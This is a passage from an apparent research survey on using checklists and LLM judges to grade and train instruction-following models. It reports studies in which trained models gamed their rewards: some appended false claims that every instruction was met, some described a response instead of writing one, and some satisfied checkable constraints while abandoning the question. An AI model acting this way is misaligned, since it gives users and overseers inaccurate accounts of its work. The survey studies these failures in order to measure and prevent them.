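If the questions cover 90% of the requirements (c) and the judge catches 80% of the omissions it is asked about (d), the check finds 72% of all omissions. Even a perfect judge would find only 90%. A missing question is also harder to notice than a bad one. Similarly, reviewers in experiments by Chen and colleagues found wrong entries in an answer key far more often than missing ones.

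A careful procedure can make a list nearly complete. Fox and colleagues wrote consultations, so they knew which facts each contained, and had models list the facts from the transcripts. In the 27 of 30 consultations whose lists passed a review by other models, the lists contained 646 of the 650 facts. But the models tended to list more facts than the human authors had. In the landlord's case, a checklist with too many items might include the tenant's phone number, and B would lose a point for omitting something the tenant never requested.

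Developers can compare a generated checklist with one written by experts. *RubricRAG* (2026) scores such lists by finding the best match between individual criteria, whatever their order. This comparison reveals an omission only if developers average the scores over the correct list. In the landlord example, all three items on the faulty list have a match on the correct list, so averaging over the generated items gives 100%. Averaging over the correct list gives 75%, because the visit times have no match.

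*RubricCraft* (2026) compares criteria and also checks the results. It classes an output as wrong if its measured correctness is below 0.8, and counts a false pass if a grader still gives that output at least 3.5 points. If correctness were the share of requirements met, A would be wrong at 75%, and its full marks from the faulty checklist would be a false pass.

The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) argues that below a certain quality, a generated checklist is worse than none. The landlord example shows how this could happen. A judge without a checklist might notice that A lacks the visit times, but a judge restricted to three questions cannot. That judge could notice if the checklist had an extra question, such as whether the response leaves out anything else the user asked for, although judges answer such open questions less reliably than specific ones.

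Human-written checklists also need checking. Before building RuVerBench, Peng and colleagues removed about 6% of the requirements in their human-written sources because they were ambiguous or impossible to verify. One requirement was for the "most up-to-date" information, with no date to measure it against.

### The cost of separate checks

Checking requirements singly costs more because the judge rereads the request and the response each time. If these have L tokens in total, and each question with its answer takes a tokens, then k requirements need

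one at a time: k × (L + a) tokens

whole list: L + k × a tokens

For the landlord email, with L at about 150 and a at 50, separate calls use 800 tokens and a single call uses 350, a trivial difference unless a developer scores millions of emails. For an average coding record in RuVerBench, with ten requirements and 200 tokens for each question and answer, separate calls use about 496,000 tokens and a single call about 51,000. Separate calls therefore add the most tokens for long records, where they also improve accuracy the most.

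A single call can recover some of the accuracy of separate checks if the judge is prompted to list the facts and check them before answering. Fox and colleagues compared the two methods on clinical notes. The single call flagged 36.9% of the notes with an omission and 6.2% of the complete ones, compared with 24.6% and 2.7% for the separate checks. It cost about a tenth as much per note, or about a third when several notes from the same consultation could share a list of facts. But the separate checks report which fact is missing, so a doctor can correct the note without searching for the problem.

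Another way to save money is to have several judges check whole lists first, then separately check only the requirements they disagree on. Pan and colleagues did this to build RubricEval. Their four judges needed about 17,000 calls to check whole lists, whereas checking all 20,685 requirements separately would have taken about 83,000. A developer could do the same with two judges that tend to make different mistakes, although this would miss any requirement that both judges got wrong.

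A third option is to use a cheaper judge. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested decision models as substitutes for general language models, and its subtitle describes them as "Cheaper, Faster, and Wrong in the Same Places". If they do make the same mistakes, they could replace a language model but would be of little use for checking its work.

### When to use code instead

A short program is often the check that takes the least compute. In *MCJudgeBench*, the response to the request for two sentences without the letter "e" is "Sunlight glows on a still pond. A fox hops near a lone tree." The first sentence complies, but the second contains the letter four times. A judge might miss this, or rate the requirement as partly met because the first sentence complies. A program that searches for the letter gets it right every time and takes almost no compute.

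Code should replace the judge when a requirement concerns the literal text and a simple rule captures what the user means. This covers word limits, banned letters, required phrases and file formats. For the landlord email, a program should count the words and a judge should answer the other three questions. Format requirements were among the hardest for the judges in RubricEval, and Pan and colleagues suggest that code would help with them.

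*Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026) divides the work in this way, using programs to check formatting, vocabulary and syntax, and GPT-4o mini to judge requirements that depend on meaning or on business and legal rules. The judge's agreement with human experts was 0.82, which the paper considers highly reliable. However, when most requirements are met, a judge can have high agreement and still be poor at detecting unmet requirements, as with the judge that always says yes.

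Programs need testing as well. Vasileva had Claude Opus 4.6 review samples of responses that a program had failed but that almost met the constraint, then checked by hand every case where Claude disagreed with the program. One fault affected at least 7,581 scored results. When a model first repeated the instruction about marking its answer and then answered, the program scored the text after the first marker instead of the last. Because the review covered only responses that had failed, it could not find any that had wrongly passed.

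## What models learn when incomplete responses are rewarded

In training, a judge's verdicts become rewards, so the model becomes more likely to write responses the judge passes. If the judge marks A's missing visit times as present, including them next time adds less to the reward. Whether the model learns to omit them depends on how much reward they still add and whether omitting them has some other advantage.

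### How over-crediting weakens the reward

Suppose the reward is the share of the landlord's four requirements that the judge passes, so including the visit times should add 0.25. In this invented case, the judge passes a part that is present 95% of the time and an omitted part 60% of the time. On average, including the times then adds only

0.25 × (0.95 − 0.60) = 0.0875

Individual rewards are also noisy. If the judge's mistakes are independent, B scores higher than A 41% of the time, the same 49% of the time, and lower 10% of the time.

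Over many examples, though, including the times still earns more reward on average. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) derives that, for pass/fail rewards, the direction of learning depends on 1 minus the sum of the judge's two error rates. Here that is 1 − 0.05 − 0.60 = 0.35. At zero, learning stops. Below zero, the judge passes responses that omit the requested part more often than responses that include it, so the model learns to omit it.

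Leaving out a part can raise the reward sooner if including it risks breaking another requirement. The visit times add about 11 words, which could push a long email over the limit. If a program checks the length without mistakes, breaking the limit lowers the reward by 0.25. Leaving out the times then raises the average reward if including them would make the email too long more than 35% of the time. With a perfect judge, leaving them out would never raise it. Over-crediting therefore reduces the reward a model loses by dropping one requirement to meet another, though it doesn't teach omission by itself.

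### All-or-nothing and fractional rewards

Most of the studies below use GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes a group of responses to the same request and learns from how they compare. Each response gets an advantage:

advantage = (its reward − the group's average reward)/(the group's standard deviation)

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The table shows the advantages for two groups of four responses, assuming a perfect judge.

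| Response | No complete email: fractional | No complete email: all-or-nothing | With B: fractional | With B: all-or-nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B, complete but curt | not in group | not in group | +1.15 | +1.73 |
| A, no visit times | +0.58 | 0 | +0.23 | −0.58 |
| C, too long | +0.58 | 0 | +0.23 | −0.58 |
| D, no "since Monday" | +0.58 | 0 | not in group | not in group |
| Refusal | −1.73 | 0 | −1.61 | −0.58 |

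When every response misses something, the all-or-nothing rule gives them all zero, so the model doesn't even learn that A is better than a refusal. The fractional rule does teach that, but it also rewards an email without visit times. It makes A more likely even when the group includes B, the complete response, because the refusal lowers the average score. For a group of A, B, C and D, however, both rules give B an advantage of +1.73 and each of the others −0.58.

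Fractional rewards can't teach a requirement that every response in the group omits. *RuACT* (2026) explains that a requirement cancels out of the comparison when every response in the group gets the same verdict on it. The paper reports on 122,768 pairs of a question and a checklist item, recorded while training Qwen3-4B on medical questions. The judge marked the item as unmet by every response in 25% of the pairs and as met by every response in 36%. The 36% could include items that every response omitted but the judge credited anyway.

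*Replay Failures as Successes* (2025) proposes learning from incomplete responses by deleting the unmet requirements from the request. Response A then becomes a correct answer to a tenant who never mentioned visit times. The model can learn from A's good parts without learning that A answers the original request.

### Training with a checklist and a trained judge

He and colleagues compared the reward rules while training Llama 4 Maverick to follow instructions. People wrote the training requests, and a fine-tuned model drafted the checklists. The model's checklist items matched those of human experts with an F1 of 0.790, so the drafts had some missing or extra items.

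The judge was another copy of Llama 4 Maverick. It was first trained on experts' item-by-item verdicts and reasons for about 5,000 requests. It was then trained with reinforcement learning on about 14,000 more requests, with a reward equal to the share of its verdicts that matched the experts'. Its agreement with experts, measured by F1, rose from 0.515 before training to 0.656 after the first stage and 0.728 after the second, about the same as o3-mini's 0.723.

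With this judge and the all-or-nothing reward, the model's score rose from 51.4% to 58.1% on AdvancedIF and from 37.4% to 40.3% on MultiChallenge, a test of longer conversations. Its score on IFEval stayed at about 90%. The table compares the reward rules on AdvancedIF.

| Reward | Complex single requests | Longer conversations | System prompts | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 60.7% | 51.0% | 42.4% | 51.4% |
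| All-or-nothing | 66.4% | 56.4% | 51.5% | 58.1% |
| Fractional | 49.8% | 64.4% | 46.5% | 53.6% |
| Half of each | 55.7% | 53.3% | 49.5% | 52.8% |

He et al. report an average of 55.7% for the mixed reward, but its three scores average 52.8%, which puts it last. They suggest that the all-or-nothing reward did best because it pushes the model to meet every requirement. AdvancedIF also uses all-or-nothing scoring, so it favours a model trained under that rule. The fractional reward was 8 points better on longer conversations but left the model worse than before on complex requests. Because the results swing so much in both directions, one comparison can't settle which rule is better.

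### Responses that claim to be complete

In early experiments, He and colleagues found the model had started adding claims such as "all instructions are followed" to its responses. These claims could persuade the judge to pass requirements the response had missed. In the landlord example, A could end with "This email includes everything you asked for", which would also mislead the tenant.

To prevent this, the team added two items to every checklist. The response had to be free of odd additions, such as long self-evaluations, and it had to end with a complete sentence. A model trained without these items wrote number jokes for a kindergarten class and followed most of them with a note on the requirements the joke met. A model trained with them wrote only the jokes. He and colleagues say the items solved the problem, but they support this with examples rather than a count.

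Another example compares the trained judge with the original Llama 4 Maverick. The request was for a party invitation with only five exclamation marks. The model trained using the original Maverick finished the invitation, then kept recounting its exclamation marks and rewriting the text. The model trained using the trained judge added no commentary, but its invitation had ten exclamation marks. Removing the false claims didn't guarantee a complete response.

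### Checklists compared with reward models

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested whether checklists are a better training signal than overall verdicts. The study used 130,000 requests from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. Four models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters wrote responses of varying quality to each request. Qwen2.5-72B then listed the ways a response could fail and gave each resulting checklist item a weight from 0 to 100.

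The team also tried drafting checklists from the request alone. Human reviewers rated the checklists based on sample responses as more comprehensive (82.0 versus 74.0), but GPT-4o rated them as less comprehensive (64.8 versus 69.2), so it is unclear which method leaves out fewer requirements. On FollowBench, the model met every requirement 75.3% of the time when trained on the checklists based on sample responses, compared with 72.8% when trained on those drafted from the request alone.

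To score a response, Qwen2.5-72B gave each item a mark from 0 to 100, and the team averaged 25 such marks. If a program could check the item exactly, it gave 0 or 100, and then

item score = (average mark from the judge + program's mark)/2

The response's score was the weighted average over all items. Averaging the judge's and the program's marks lets a clear failure earn credit. If the judge gave C 80 for length and the program gave 0, C would get 40 for length despite breaking the limit.

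At first, models also sometimes gamed this training by writing an overview of the response instead of the response itself. In the tenant example, this would mean describing a good email instead of writing one. Viswanathan and colleagues therefore added a maximum-weight item to every checklist for judging whether the response addressed the request directly and had a suitable tone.

That item could lower B's score below A's. Suppose all five items have equal weight, and the judge gives A 60 for the missing visit times and 100 for everything else, for an average of 92. If B gets 100 for each of the landlord's requirements but 50 on the added item because it is curt, it averages 90. The training data would then list A as the better email.

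The team had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct write two responses to each request and kept the 40% of pairs that differed most on at least one checklist item. They then trained the model on these pairs using direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from chosen and rejected responses without a separate reinforcement learning loop. Two baselines used reward models to choose the better response. Two others used Qwen2.5-72B without a checklist, one by having it give a single overall mark and the other, based on UltraFeedback, by averaging its marks for four general qualities. A fifth baseline trained the model to imitate Qwen2.5-72B's responses.

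| Training signal | IFEval, loose | IFEval, strict | InFoBench | FollowBench, all met | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 72.5 | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 | 33.5 |
| Checklists | 77.3 | 72.6 | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 | 36.2 |
| Skywork reward model | 75.8 | 68.0 | 82.0 | 69.5 | 55.1 | 44.8 |
| ArmoRM reward model | 73.8 | 70.2 | 83.5 | 70.4 | 50.8 | 37.6 |
| Judge, overall mark | 73.0 | 68.9 | 76.1 | 70.3 | 51.0 | 28.8 |
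| Judge, four qualities | 71.5 | 69.1 | 80.0 | 72.6 | 52.8 | 33.7 |
| Imitation | 66.9 | 64.1 | 73.5 | 69.9 | 32.6 | 36.1 |

Checklists were the only signal that didn't lower any of these scores, although the gain on strict IFEval was only 0.1 points. The most informative comparison is with the judge's overall mark, because the same judge produced both signals using nearly identical prompts. Checklists scored 8 points higher than the overall mark on InFoBench and 5 points higher on FollowBench. The Skywork reward model did better than checklists on the two general chatbot tests, especially AlpacaEval. The FollowBench average reported for the four-qualities judge is doubtful, since the paper's own results for each level average about 70.1.

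Checklists also helped with FollowBench's content requirements, which a response can easily leave out, such as a request to also consider inflation when predicting interest rates. The model met every requirement in 60.0% of these requests before training, 66.4% after training with checklists, and 52.8% after training with Skywork. The drop with Skywork fits the idea that overall scores teach models to neglect parts of a request. However, the percentages move in steps of 0.8 points, which suggests about 125 responses, so the changes amount to eight more complete responses with checklists and nine fewer with Skywork. The percentages also don't show how many failures were omissions.

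Skywork predicted preferences better than the checklist scores did on the original RewardBench, scoring 89.9% against 80.7% on the benchmark's hard chat questions. A reward that predicts preferences better can therefore be worse for teaching a model to follow instructions.

### Training with a judge that over-credits

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured how a judge's mistakes add up during training. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions, once with GPT-4o mini as the judge and once with the more accurate gpt-oss-120b. Every 25 training steps, three stronger judges checked the same responses. When the training judge started to pass a rubric item, the team counted the pass as wrong if all three stronger judges rejected it.

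With GPT-4o mini as the judge, the share of new credits that were wrong rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With gpt-oss-120b, the share stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. GPT-5.4 then described the cause of each of the 53,447 wrong credits, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions. In 32.9% of cases, the item required two things and the judge accepted one. A judge making this error would pass an email that offers only Thursday evening when the item also requires Saturday morning. In another 34.6%, the judge either inferred content that the response never stated or overlooked a missing reason or qualification.

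Most of the wrong credits therefore went to responses with something missing. But the mix of causes barely changed during training, and across 500 prompts the trained model met 42.5% of the checklist items that required something to be present, up from 27.6%. These items carried about 90% of the checklists' weight.

Because most of the reward depended on what a response included, the medical model trained with gpt-oss-120b learned to write too much. When the stronger judges compared its responses with the original model's without a checklist, they rated it 1.07 points higher for completeness on a seven-point scale, but 0.85 lower for accuracy and 2.91 lower for conciseness. They preferred the original model on 78.4% of prompts.

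In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) dropped a random 30% or 50% of the checklist items at each training step and scored every response to a prompt on the rest. When they kept every item, a medical model's score from GPT-4o mini, the training judge, rose to 72%, while its score from Claude Sonnet 4.6 peaked at 31.2% and then fell. Dropping half the items raised the average score Claude gave the 8-billion-parameter model late in training from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine, and from 50.4% to 57.4% in science.

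Randomly leaving items out of a checklist can therefore help, because the model can't rely on a trick that satisfies one fixed item, and each item still counts at many of the training steps. But if a faulty checklist never mentions the visit times, the model never gets a reward for including them.

Two other methods target undeserved credit directly. *Instructions are all you need* (2025) trains a reward model to judge single requirements, and its examples of failure are responses written to a request that lacked the requirement. An email written before the tenant mentioned visit times would be such an example. *MetaRubric* (2026) limits the credit for each item according to how much of the requirement the response covers and supports.

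### When the reward leaves out the main task

Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, studied a reward that always ignored part of the request. Each training request combined a question with one to five constraints that a program could check. The reward was the share of constraints met, so the model could earn the full reward without answering the question. Existing models already sometimes meet constraints this way. When a constraint required exactly five numbers, DeepSeek V4 Pro replied "No. 0 1 2 3 4" to a question it had answered well without the constraint.

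The team trained Qwen3 and Tülu 3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters in five settings. They measured constraint satisfaction on Pyatkin and colleagues' IFBench and had GPT-5.6 Sol rate the answers from 1 to 10. The table shows the averages.

| Stage | All constraints met | Answer quality |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.98% | 4.51 |
| After training on constraints alone | 44.93% | 2.96 |
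| After training with an added bonus | 34.64% | 4.59 |

When a model went from failing a prompt's constraints to meeting them, its answer quality fell by 2.05 points on average. Qwen3-1.7B's responses also shrank from 485 to 152 tokens. The bonus in the last row rewarded responses that still looked like plausible answers to the question alone, according to the model's probabilities before training. This bonus preserved quality but lost more than half of the gain in constraint satisfaction.

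### Whether trained models omit more

None of these studies counts omissions before and after training. Yoon and colleagues come closest, inferring that the models left out content to satisfy the constraints because answers became shorter and worse at the same time. They also report the share of requirements met on AdvancedIF's complex requests, which fell in three of the five settings, including from 56.8% to 50.1% for Qwen3-1.7B, and rose slightly in the other two. But this measure does not distinguish missing parts from wrong or half-finished ones.

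Other changes could explain part of the decline. GPT-5.6 Sol was instructed to consider depth and creativity, so it may have marked down short but complete answers. Some constraints are hard to combine with a full answer, and training may also have made the text less coherent. Even if omissions did increase, the cause wouldn't be a judge giving incomplete responses too much credit, because programs checked the constraints and the reward didn't depend on the rest of the request.

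The results from Mahmoud and colleagues don't establish that over-crediting leads to omission either. When GPT-4o mini was the judge during training, the medical model's score on HealthBench, a separate medical test, peaked at 0.293 and ended at 0.277, still three quarters of its improvement. But judges working without a checklist rated its overall quality 2.26 points lower than the original model's, compared with a drop of 0.95 points after training with gpt-oss-120b. Neither result isolates omissions, because HealthBench also measures other things and the lower ratings could come from padding or factual errors.

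To test directly whether crediting missing parts teaches models to omit them, researchers would need to vary only how often the judge does so. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces a testbed that adds known biases to a judge, which could make this possible. Researchers could train copies of one model with judges that credit 0%, 30% or 60% of omitted parts, then have people count the missing, partly met and wrong parts in responses from before and after training. If omissions increased with the judge's error rate while response length and other failures stayed about the same, the judge's errors would be the likely cause.
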